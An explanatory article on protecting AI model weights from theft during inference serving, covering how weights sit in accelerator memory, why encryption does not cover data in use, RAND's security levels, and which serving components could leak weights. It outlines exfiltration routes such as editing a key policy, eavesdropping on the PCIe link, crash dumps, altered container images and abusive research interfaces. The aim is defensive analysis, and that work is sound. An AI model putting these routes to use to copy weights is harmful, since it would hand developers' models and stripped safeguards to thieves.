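# Model weight security in AI inference serving

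## What happens to a model's weights when it is served?

Model weight security in inference serving means protecting a trained AI model from theft while it is answering users. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Serving, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer requests. The developer (the company that trained the model and owns its weights) would prefer to keep the weights in as few places as possible. But a chip needs the weights in its memory in readable form to compute an answer, so a model with many users has readable weights on many machines. Those machines often belong to a different company, the operator.

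Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only enough computing power and the architecture, which is the arrangement of mathematical operations that the weights fit into. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a much smaller piece of information and more employees need to know it. A thief might also infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

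The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Request filters, usage logs and account bans are part of the developer's service, so they don't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken those refusals. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

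All this concerns closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Other developers publish their weights, and there is no point in guarding one copy of a model that anyone can download. Open models are still useful examples here, because developers of closed models rarely describe in detail how their models are laid out in memory. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and engineers have since described that model's memory layout in detail.

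### From storage into memory

Before serving starts, the weights are files on a disk or in cloud storage. The machine that will run them has a host, which is a server with an ordinary processor and operating system, and several accelerators attached to it. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A program called an inference engine (vLLM and SGLang are two common ones) loads the weights, groups incoming requests and runs the model.

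*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights move from the host's memory to the accelerators' memory when the service starts, and stay there for as long as it runs. Every computation reads the weights without changing them, so a deployment may answer millions of requests with the same weights.

For now, a large model's weights have to be in the accelerator's own memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor. HBM is much faster than ordinary server memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give rough figures of 1,638 GB per second for one current HBM stack and 51 GB per second for a module of ordinary server memory. Memory on the processor chip itself is even faster but far too small to hold the weights. Two chip companies, Cerebras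 and Groq, originally tried to do without external memory, but both had to add it later when language models outgrew their chips.

### One request, step by step

When a user sends a question, software first splits the text into tokens. The model then processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. This phase is called prefill. In each layer, the accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by that layer's weights and relates each token to the ones before it. It keeps some of the intermediate results, called the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

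In the second phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each token requires another forward pass, which takes the previous pass's result as input. A 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes, and each pass reads weights from HBM again.

The speed of that reading limits how fast the model can generate text. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, or 14 GB, running on an Nvidia A100 accelerator that reads 2,039 GB per second. One pass through the weights therefore takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to around 145 tokens per second. The multiplications take much less time, so most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle while the data arrives.

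Operators use the idle capacity by batching, which means running many users' requests through the model together. Ramani and Tantawi (2026) explain in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* that the accelerator loads each layer's weights once per pass and uses them for every token in the batch. In modern engines, a finished request can leave the batch after any pass and a waiting one can take its place without holding up the others.

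Many users can share one copy of the weights, so no user needs a private copy. On a busy service, the weights are in use almost all the time, so the operator has no time to lock them away between requests.

### How much room the weights take

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). A trillion is a convenient size for an example. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights occupy 1 TB. One of AMD's MI300X accelerators has 192 GB of HBM, so no single chip can hold the model. AMD also sells the chip in a platform of eight, and the sum then works out:

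8 × 192 GB = 1.536 TB of memory  
1.536 TB − 1 TB of weights = 0.536 TB left over

The remaining half a terabyte or so has to hold the KV caches of all current conversations and the engine's other working data. The amount of free memory depends heavily on the precision of the weights. At two bytes per weight, the model would need 2 TB and would not fit on the eight chips, while at half a byte it would leave about 1 TB free.

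Splitting a model across accelerators in this way is called sharding. In an even split, each of the eight chips holds 125 GB of weights. At the MI300X's top speed of 5.3 TB per second, a chip can read its share in about 24 milliseconds. A replica is one complete working copy of the model, on however many chips it needs.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has a trillion weights at one byte each, like the example. But the smallest deployment in vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide to running the model on Nvidia's H800, uses 16 accelerators. An H800 has only 80 GB of memory, so eight of them could not hold even the weights alone.

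Kimi K3 is larger, at 2.78 trillion weights, but most are stored in about four bits each, so the model takes up 1.56 TB. AMD (2026) worked out where every part of it goes on a server with eight MI355X accelerators. Each chip receives about 205 GB of weights. The total, about 1.64 TB, is slightly more than the original files because the engine copies some of the smaller matrices onto every chip. It slices most of the others, so each chip holds a strip of nearly every large matrix. A thief who copied the contents of one accelerator would get roughly an eighth of the model, in strips, and could not run the model from that alone.

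K3 is also a "mixture of experts". Its layers contain 896 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them, plus two that all tokens share. This saves a great deal of computation, because only about 103 billion weights are used to produce any one token. The next token may need different experts, so the full set must stay loaded, as AMD notes. The design therefore saves no memory, and rarely used weights are as exposed as the rest.

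After loading the weights and reserving space for one million-token conversation, AMD still had about 83 GiB free on each chip, before some further overheads. But vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips.

A service often runs more than one replica. Prefill makes heavy demands on a chip's arithmetic and decode on its memory, so operators increasingly run the two phases on separate machines. In one arrangement that vLLM tested for K3, an eight-accelerator prefill replica passes each request to a 16-accelerator decode replica. This requires two copies of the weights even before the operator adds replicas to handle more traffic.

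### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Developers encrypt model weights, but how much this helps depends on the state the weights are in. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so someone who steals the disk can't read them without the key. Encryption in transit protects data moving across a network from eavesdroppers. Both are routine, but neither protects the weights of a running model, which are data in use.

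The chip needs plaintext weights to compute correct results, because ordinary ciphers do not preserve multiplication. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 6, the correct product is 3. Encryption replaces the weight with random-looking bits, which might represent −41.2 when read as a number. The chip would then calculate −247.2, and decrypting that result would not yield 3. The next layer would therefore receive a meaningless input.

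Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers while they remain encrypted. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, and they treated full decryption as a requirement.

In practice, the weights are stored in HBM as plaintext. Keeping them encrypted there would mean decrypting each weight as it is used, on every pass, while a current accelerator reads several terabytes per second from its memory. Jain and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive. The weights are in plaintext even under confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to shut out the machine's own operator, because on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips it controls access to HBM without encrypting the contents.

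A developer can truthfully report that it encrypts its weights in storage and on every network link, but anyone who gains access to the accelerators' memory can still read the weights while the model is running.

### RAND's security levels

How much this matters depends on the attacker. An amateur is unlikely to read an accelerator's memory in a guarded data centre, but an intelligence service may have several ways to do it. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales and extends them to trade secrets other than weights. It calls the original security levels WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for "weight", but the shorter names remain common.

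| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
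| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines the higher security levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most of them. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

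Each level also has a list of measures, which includes all those from the levels below. SL1 includes best-effort encryption of stored weights. SL2 adds proper key management and encryption in transit. Protection for weights in use starts only at SL4, with confidential computing "when available". By that standard, encrypting disks and network traffic addresses only the part of the problem covered by the two lowest levels.

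RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 called for keeping weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, but made an exception for production use because a public service has to be reachable. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable at the time and that production models needed more research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since based a data-centre standard on SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) now holds that SL5 facilities built specially for serving are possible with proven technology, provided that their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security and emergency response, but acknowledges that these constraints limit their use elsewhere.

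## Which parts of a serving system can read the weights?

A public AI service runs many programs besides the model. Some check accounts and spread requests over the replicas, while others install updates, collect logs or restart failed machines. Most of these programs don't need the weights, but a thief may still be able to reach the weights through them.

### Drawing the system

Security engineers usually start with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five kinds of element. A process receives data and changes it or passes it on, and a data store holds data. An external entity, such as a user, is outside the designer's control. Data flows connect these three elements, and a trust boundary marks each place where the level of trust changes.

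According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, trust boundaries typically lie between the public internet and a private network, between two virtual machines (software-made computers that share a physical server), and between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. When a call crosses a boundary, the system often needs to check who the caller is and what the caller may do. After drawing the diagram, the engineers ask what an attacker could do at each element.

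Threat modelling normally covers every sort of harm to a system. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes a narrower version that examines how selected data could be attacked and defended. The guide is a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which still plans to finalise it. For model weights, the method means following the weights through the system and noting everything that can read them, move them or control who gets them.

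Where the boundaries go depends on whom the developer trusts. In *CloakLM*, Jain and colleagues trust the rented virtual machine and the drivers and firmware of its accelerators, but not the wiring between the chips or the neighbouring machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the stricter assumption that the attacker controls everything outside the hardware-protected area. Everything on the trusted side is part of the "trusted computing base", which the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* explains as the set of functions on which everything else depends. Calling a component trusted in this sense means only that the protection fails if the component does.

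The three paths below assume a common arrangement in which the developer rents virtual machines with accelerators from a cloud company and runs its own software in them. The cloud company is the operator, which owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. The paths also assume no confidential computing, because according to Jain and colleagues, most serving today runs without it.

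### The path of the weights

The weights start out as encrypted files in cloud storage. The key is usually in a key management service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. A good KMS never releases its keys, but decrypts data on request for anyone its policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief therefore has to be on the list of authorised users, rather than know the key.

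Conventional security advice concentrates on this stage. RAND's list of controls for the weights of deployed models includes encryption at rest and in transit, role-based access, and separate network segments for the systems that process weights, but no control that protects the plaintext in memory during computation. RAND also recommends regular backups, which create more copies to guard.

When a replica starts, a loader fetches the encrypted files and decrypts them through the KMS, producing the first plaintext copy. The loader may be part of the inference engine or a separate program. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, it contains no secrets and can load many different models, so it seldom needs changing, which makes it easier to audit. Auditors have to establish that the loader uses the weights only as serving requires and doesn't, for example, write a copy to a log or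 send one over the network.

Once decrypted, the weights pass through the host's ordinary memory. Other ordinary programs can't read them there, but the operating system can, because it manages every program's memory, and so can the hypervisor beneath it. *LLMs in Cloud*, a 2026 discussion of cloud architecture, lists the hypervisor and the operator's administrators among the threats, because an administrator with full ("root") privileges can inspect raw memory and extract the weights. The loader may erase the copy in host memory as soon as the accelerators have theirs, but an operator may want to keep it so that replicas can restart quickly.

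The weights travel from host memory to the accelerators over the PCIe link, the standard connection between a server's processor and its accelerators. Without confidential computing, they are sent unencrypted. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier attack in which an observer on this link rebuilt a neural network exactly from the captured traffic. The weights are sent when a replica starts, so an eavesdropper who starts listening later has to wait for the next restart. The wait may be short on a service that adds and removes replicas as demand changes.

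Once the weights are in HBM, anyone who copies that memory gets raw bytes without the engine's record of where each matrix is stored. Lacking that record is little obstacle, because PyTorch, the software library underneath many engines, and vLLM both place weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order. According to Jain and colleagues, an attacker can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and what shape its matrices have. A component can therefore leak a usable model even if it contains no code for interpreting models.

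The last part is the links between accelerators. Nvidia's NVLink connects chips within a server or rack. Between racks, operators use networks with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor. While a sharded replica answers requests, each chip normally keeps its own slice of the weights and sends only intermediate results to the others. But these networks can also carry slices of the model, for instance when a new replica loads. An accelerator on the same network may also be able to access a neighbour's memory, which Jain and colleagues treat as a separate line of attack. Someone could therefore obtain weights through a link that normally carries only intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these connections out of their analysis.

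### The path of a request

A user's request first reaches a gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes gateways that check identities, count tokens, enforce usage limits and filter content. To filter content, the gateway has to read users' prompts and the model's answers. It doesn't need the weights and usually runs on a different machine from the ones that hold them. In some designs, such as services for AI agents, operators place a gateway among the computing machines, so an attacker who broke into it would start closer to the weights.

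A scheduler then picks a replica and decides when the request joins a batch. It doesn't need the weights for either task. It may need only queue lengths and prompt lengths, but it also reads the prompt if it looks for a replica that has already processed the same opening text. A separate program, the orchestrator, starts and stops whole replicas.

The inference engine applies the weights to each request, but much of its work doesn't involve them. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a system that hides users' prompts from the cloud provider by splitting up the engine's work. Every operation that uses the learned weights stays on the provider's hardware. The rest runs in a protected virtual machine with the user's data. The virtual machine's tasks include rescaling numbers between steps, scoring how strongly tokens relate to each other, and choosing the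 next token. The user's side can observe the pattern of the computation but does not receive the weights.

Talaria protects prompts from a provider that already has the weights, so it does not help a developer who distrusts the cloud company. Its design is still informative because it separates the code that chooses the next token from the code that multiplies by the weights. An ordinary engine runs both in the same process, so a flaw in either could expose the weights.

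The KV cache is on the same chips as the weights. It is sensitive because it derives from users' prompts, but it is not a copy of the weights. If prefill and decode run on separate machines, the cache also crosses the network between them. Researchers are working on keeping different users' data apart inside a shared engine. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), for example, tracks on the GPU which user each piece of data belongs to, with little slowdown. The same approach can't isolate the weights, because every user's request uses the same copy.

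The request path returns the model's answers. An attacker can collect many of them and train a smaller model to imitate the original, which Guo and Tomlinson list as a distillation attack. The imitation copies some of the model's behaviour, but the attacker does not obtain the weights. The attack requires no more access than an ordinary customer has.

### The control path

Engineers and automated tools manage the machines through the control plane, the interfaces used to start, configure, update and monitor them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that administrators can use these interfaces to shut a service down, duplicate it or change its security policy. None of this requires reading the weights or prompts, but it determines which software will read them.

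The engine reaches the serving machine as a container image, a package holding a program and the libraries it depends on. A build system assembles the image and a registry stores it. An attacker who alters the image can run code where the weights are in plaintext, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target". Reviewing the source code can miss tampering, because the finished program may differ from the source. Their preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties build the program independently and check that the results are identical.

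Much of an image comes from third parties. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch automatically installed a malicious package called torchtriton that an attacker had planted, one of the cases Guo and Tomlinson cite. The tools that build the image can also be a weak point. A speaker at a 2016 security conference showed that a toolkit for building protected programs downloaded some of its components over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them.

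Once the image exists, an orchestrator such as Kubernetes chooses a machine, starts a container from the image and replaces the container if it fails. The orchestrator also gives the container its credentials and connects it to storage. Someone who controls the orchestrator could start an altered engine with the real engine's credentials, and a KMS that checks only credentials would decrypt the weights for it. The orchestrator doesn't need this power to do its job. In Nvidia's reference architecture for confidential containers, Kubernetes still schedules the work, but a separate service releases the key only after checking what software is running.

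An attacker may be able to read the weights without touching the serving machines, in which case protections on the accelerators would not detect the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a case in which an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key protects them. The attacker then makes one edit to the key's policy to become an authorised user, and the key management service (KMS) decrypts the files.

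Logs are mainly a risk to users' privacy, because operators record prompts and answers to detect abuse and satisfy auditors. They don't normally contain weights. But the programs that collect logs and measurements often run on the serving machine with administrator rights, so they may be able to read the weights. To limit this access, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that cloud companies avoid installing their own control programs inside customers' virtual machines.

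Crash dumps can expose the weights more directly. When a program fails, the system can save its memory to a file so that engineers can look for the cause. If the dump includes the accelerators' memory, it includes the weights. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on eight chips, a full dump from one chip would contain 125 GB of weights. The team may keep its dumps somewhere with much weaker protection than the serving machine. Debuggers can also expose the weights, because they let a person inspect a running program. Confidential computing turns such features off inside the protected area. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also bans interactive coding on machines with direct access to the weights and requires engineers to test and sign all code before it runs there.

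The baseboard management controller is a small, separate computer on the server's motherboard that sits below the operating system. Administrators use it to restart and repair machines remotely, even when the main system is down. Guo and Tomlinson warn that it can update firmware and control how the server boots, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to bypass the operating system's protections.

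### The NIST draft and the missing inspection points

NIST's own map of an AI data centre is coarser than these three paths. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, Special Publication 800-239, came out on July 27, 2026, with comments due by September 25. It adapts NIST's earlier security work on supercomputers and divides the data centre's computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the servers and accelerators that train and run models.
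- The data storage zone holds datasets and other stored files.
- The access zone connects the data centre to the outside and contains the AI gateway.
- The management zone contains the tools for configuring, monitoring and auditing the rest.

The weights travel from the storage zone to the computing zone, requests arrive through the access zone, and most of the control path starts in the management zone. The zones help an operator decide where to place checks, but they are too broad to show which components can read the weights. The computing zone alone contains the loader, the engine, the hypervisor and every link between the chips.

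The draft pays particular attention to tenants, the customers who share a data centre. Operators may rent out fractions of an accelerator to keep it busy, and Guo and Tomlinson list several ways one tenant could then harm another. Data could leak between them, or one could infer the other's secrets from side effects such as timing. A tenant could also escape from its container or virtual machine into the host or into adjacent memory. If the system doesn't clear an accelerator's memory when a task ends, the next tenant may find remnants of the last one's data, so shutting down a replica does not by itself remove a developer's weights from the machine.

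The draft describes a three-way "trust dilemma", a phrase from an Nvidia white paper. Users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators want to protect their data centres from malicious code and hostile tenants. These aims conflict. An operator could look for malicious code by scanning all the memory on its machines, but a scanner with that much access could also read the weights and the prompts. Without scanning, the operator has to accept software it can't inspect. Guo and Tomlinson suggest confidential computing, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and "zero trust", an approach in which every user, device and program must keep proving its right to access.

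The inference engine has legitimate access to all the weights in its replica, so zero trust can't prevent an attacker who compromises the engine from stealing the model. It could plausibly prevent theft by an attacker who compromises only the gateway.

The draft explicitly excludes buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and personnel, which NIST plans to treat separately. Some omissions within its scope matter more here. Guo and Tomlinson say that accelerators keep model parameters in HBM, but they do not discuss someone copying a running model's weights out of it. The accelerator threats they list are leftover data and an attack that corrupts memory to make a model less accurate. They also have no entry on the links between accelerators, although they have one on the links between data centres.

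Those links are a main concern of *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It compares widely used security standards with the way AI data centres work. Most of the standards rely on an organisation being able to divide its network into segments and inspect the traffic between them. In an AI cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators inside the cluster, in volumes that make inspection impractical. The report concludes that accelerator networks lack the necessary inspection and enforcement points. SecurityWeek, reporting on an analysis by Lava Labs, also describes these networks as often unencrypted, poorly monitored and highly privileged.

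The Foundation for American Innovation studied data centres that train models and have a single owner and tenant, and it set serving aside as a further complication. Its finding that the wider network lacks an inspection point applies only partly to serving. The gap matters less when a replica fits on one eight-accelerator server, because the replica's internal traffic stays inside that server. The gap is much the same as in training when a replica spans several servers or a service passes requests from prefill machines to decode machines, and sharing the network with other tenants makes it worse.

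The think tank's warning about the control plane applies to inference serving with little change. The think tank calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because compromising one can affect a whole cluster, and it recommends that operators give the management network their highest level of protection.

### Component by component

The table assumes rented virtual machines without confidential computing. "Needs them" means that the component could not do its job without plaintext weights.

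| Component | Who usually controls it | Plaintext weights? | Prompts? | Could it release weights without reading them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage and backups | Developer's account, operator's service | No | No | No, if the keys are elsewhere |
| Key management service | Operator or developer | No | No | Yes, to anyone its policy allows |
| Loader | Developer | Needs them | No | Reads them directly |
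| Operating system and drivers in the virtual machine | Developer | Can read them | Can read them | Reads them directly |
| Hypervisor | Operator | Can read them | Can read them | Reads them directly |
| PCIe link | Operator | Carries them at start-up | Carries them as tokens | Exposes them to an eavesdropper |
| Accelerator and HBM | Operator's hardware, developer's software | Needs them | Yes, as tokens | Reads them directly |
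| Links between accelerators | Operator | Sometimes carry them | In processed form | Yes, if one device can reach another's memory |
| Gateway | Developer | No | Yes | Only by passing on an attack |
| Request scheduler | Developer | No | Sometimes | Only by passing on an attack |
| Inference engine | Developer | Needs them | Yes | Reads them directly |
| KV cache | Developer | No | In processed form | No |
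| Build system and image registry | Developer | No | No | Yes, by supplying an altered engine |
| Orchestrator | Developer or operator | No | No | Yes, by starting an altered engine |
| Cloud administration interface | Operator runs it, developer's staff use it | No | No | Yes, by changing a key policy |
| Logging and monitoring | Both | Not normally | Often | Yes, if its programs have administrator rights |
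| Crash dumps and debuggers | Both | Can read them | Can read them | Reads them directly |
| Baseboard management controller | Operator | Not normally | Not normally | Yes, by changing what the server boots |

Only three of the 18 components need the plaintext weights: the loader, the inference engine and the accelerator. Another five can read or carry them because of their position in the system. Six more normally never receive the weights, but someone who controlled one of them could still extract the weights. Five of those six belong to the control path, and the sixth, the key management service, acts on instructions from it.

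The first group is hard to shrink, but a developer can limit the others. Thiergart and colleagues propose "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that contain only the systems with direct access to the weights and as little other software as possible. RAND's design for highly secure serving facilities also partitions the system strictly, and it adds links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An ordinary cloud service has far more connections between its parts, so its developer can audit every line of the loader and the engine and still lose the weights if an attacker obtains an administrator's password.

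## Who runs the machines, and is the circle wider than for training or research?

A developer that serves its model from one rented data centre has to trust one cloud company. Developers of popular models usually have several such arrangements at once, and each puts a different group of people near the weights.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer owns the data centre, employs the technicians and holds the encryption keys. No other company runs the machines, although suppliers and maintenance contractors may enter the building.

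When a developer rents virtual machines from a large cloud company, the cloud company controls the hypervisor and everything beneath it, while the developer controls what runs inside the virtual machines. The developer decides who may use the encryption keys but often stores them in the cloud company's key management service.

Cloud companies also sell access to models directly, through services such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. Customers send prompts to the cloud company and pay it for the answers, and the cloud company may run the model as well as the hardware. According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies a developer's model and software into accounts that an Amazon team operates and the developer can't enter. This keeps customers' prompts from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring its own weights there.

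Smaller companies that specialise in GPUs, such as CoreWeave, often rent out whole servers without a hypervisor. The developer then controls more of the software than it would at a large cloud company. The GPU company still has physical access, and if it leases space in another firm's building, that firm's staff can reach the machines too.

The developer gives up the most control when it installs the model at a customer's site. RAND calls this on-premises deployment and defines it as a separate organisation running the model independently. The customer can open the server, attach equipment to it and take as long as it likes.

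| Arrangement | Physical access | Who administers the host | Who controls the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Rented cloud servers | Cloud company | Cloud company outside the virtual machine, developer inside it | Developer sets the policy, often in the cloud company's KMS |
| Cloud company's model service | Cloud company | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company's service has to be able to decrypt |
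| Smaller GPU cloud | GPU company, sometimes also its landlord | Often the developer | Usually the developer |
| Customer's site | Customer | Customer, sometimes with the developer | Customer, unless the hardware releases the key only to approved software |

These divisions are typical, but a large developer can negotiate different ones. Controlling the keys also matters less once a replica is running and its weights are in plaintext.

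Using a large cloud company can still improve security. RAND counts standard cloud providers' data centres as meeting its physical requirements for SL2, which a young company might struggle to meet in its own building. RAND's stricter SL3 benchmark requires weights held in a cloud to be on a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard service, and stored on machines that are not shared with other organisations.

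### Where Claude, GPT and Gemini run

Anthropic's Claude has the widest known deployment of the three. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, in November 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company with partnerships at all three major cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic trained and served its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

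A model sold through one company's cloud may run on another company's machines. When Claude first appeared in Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic's documentation stated that the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft's cloud handled access and billing. Counting sales channels can therefore overstate how many companies hold the weights.

Microsoft has sold OpenAI's GPT models through its Azure cloud since 2023. OpenAI has also contracted for computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, though these contracts don't show how much of the capacity serves users and how much trains new models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to use their chips alongside Nvidia's, starting in 2026.

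Google owns Gemini, the data centres and the TPUs, so it can serve the model without handing the weights to another operator. But it also offers Gemini for customers' own data centres, on Nvidia hardware with confidential computing.

Each additional chip type or site adds risk because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. elsiejang1 writes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that limits on energy and building permits will push many AI data centres outside the West, to sites it considers especially vulnerable. A government there might pressure local staff, regardless of the developer's contract.

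### Is serving the widest exposure?

Which stage brings the most people and machines close to the weights depends on what one counts, though security writers often treat serving as that stage. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect a model but doesn't rank them by exposure, and companies rarely publish figures. The comparison below is therefore based on how developers typically run each environment.

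| Environment | Plaintext copies | Machines | Operators | Duration | Contact with the public | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Often many within one run | Very many, at few sites | Few | Months | None | Training engineers, host administrators |
| Research on trained models | Few at a time, sometimes untracked | Few per experiment | Few | Repeated short periods | None | Potentially many researchers |
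| Internal use | Few to many | Depends on staff demand | Few | Often from before release until retirement | Indirect, through outside documents | Few engineers, host administrators |
| Public API | At least one per replica | Many, at many sites | Often several | Continuous from release to retirement | Constant | Few engineers, operators' administrators |
| On-premises | At least one per customer | Few per site | One more with each customer | Length of the contract | Depends on the customer | Customers' administrators |

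Serving doesn't clearly use more machines than training. If each serving replica needs eight accelerators, a thousand replicas need 8,000. IAPS describes the clusters used to develop and deploy leading models as having hundreds of thousands of chips. In a large training run, groups of chips usually process different data with the same weights, so one run may hold many complete copies. For most of the run, however, the model is unfinished, and the machines are concentrated at a few closely controlled sites.

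The public API more clearly exceeds training in how long it runs and how much contact it has with strangers. A training run ends after some months, but a successful model may answer requests day and night until the developer retires it. The API also accepts requests from anonymous customers, which training machines don't need to do. RAND's category for it includes fine-tuning by customers and the release of token probabilities, which give outsiders more ways to interact with the model than plain text does.

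On-premises deployment can involve more operators than a public API. A developer with three cloud partners has three outside operators to assess, while one that installs its model at 50 customers' sites has 50. Each customer may run only one server, so counting machines alone would greatly understate the risk.

These counts don't measure the probability of theft, which also depends on how well each site is secured. Suppose ten well-run serving sites each have a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of one another. The chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. One poorly secured research server with a 20% chance would be a bigger risk than all ten sites together. RAND likewise notes that a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure extra copy, however well the developer protects the rest.

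### Why researchers may be the greater risk

People who study a trained model often need to change it, look inside it or run unusual code on it, whereas a serving system does the same few things for every request. This difference is the best argument against treating serving as the most dangerous environment.

RAND's benchmark for SL2 accounts for untracked copies of the weights that researchers may have made, for instance by moving them to a separate server for an experiment. Under the benchmark, the developer should either prevent non-compliant copies or regularly search the network for them. Employees lose the ability to make additional copies only at SL3. The weights then stay in a few centrally managed places, possibly with separate copies for training, research and production.

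SL3 also removes direct read access, even for authorised staff, who must use restricted interfaces instead. For production, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only output tokens or their scores. Research is harder to restrict, and RAND proposes two interfaces to support fine-tuning. One takes numerical representations of tokens and returns the outputs of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients for that layer, which indicate how its outputs should change, and returns gradients for the inputs.

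Even a little extra flexibility can defeat such a scheme. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that reads one weight by its position, which a program can call repeatedly until it has the whole model. At a million calls per second, copying a trillion weights would take less than 12 days. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply an arbitrary loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. An engineer could write a "loss" that reports the values of a few weights instead of an error.

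RAND's interviewees disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks restricted interfaces would ease the conflict between security and productivity, because people could work with a model without being able to copy it.

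A developer can therefore limit read access more easily in serving than in research, because the serving software is fixed and few people need to change it. This helps only if the developer locks the system down, and software restrictions do little to stop a technician who can touch the hardware.

An operator's technicians and administrators may also become targets for recruitment. RAND points out that a spy agency needn't reveal itself to its recruits. It can pose as another organisation and invent a purpose that suits the person's beliefs, or present a harmful act as a routine favour. Each new operator adds employees who could be approached this way, and the developer doesn't hire or vet them.

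### The dispute over insiders at cloud companies

In 2025, users of the online forum LessWrong argued over whether Anthropic had promised to protect Claude from its own cloud providers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and protect weights from theft, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

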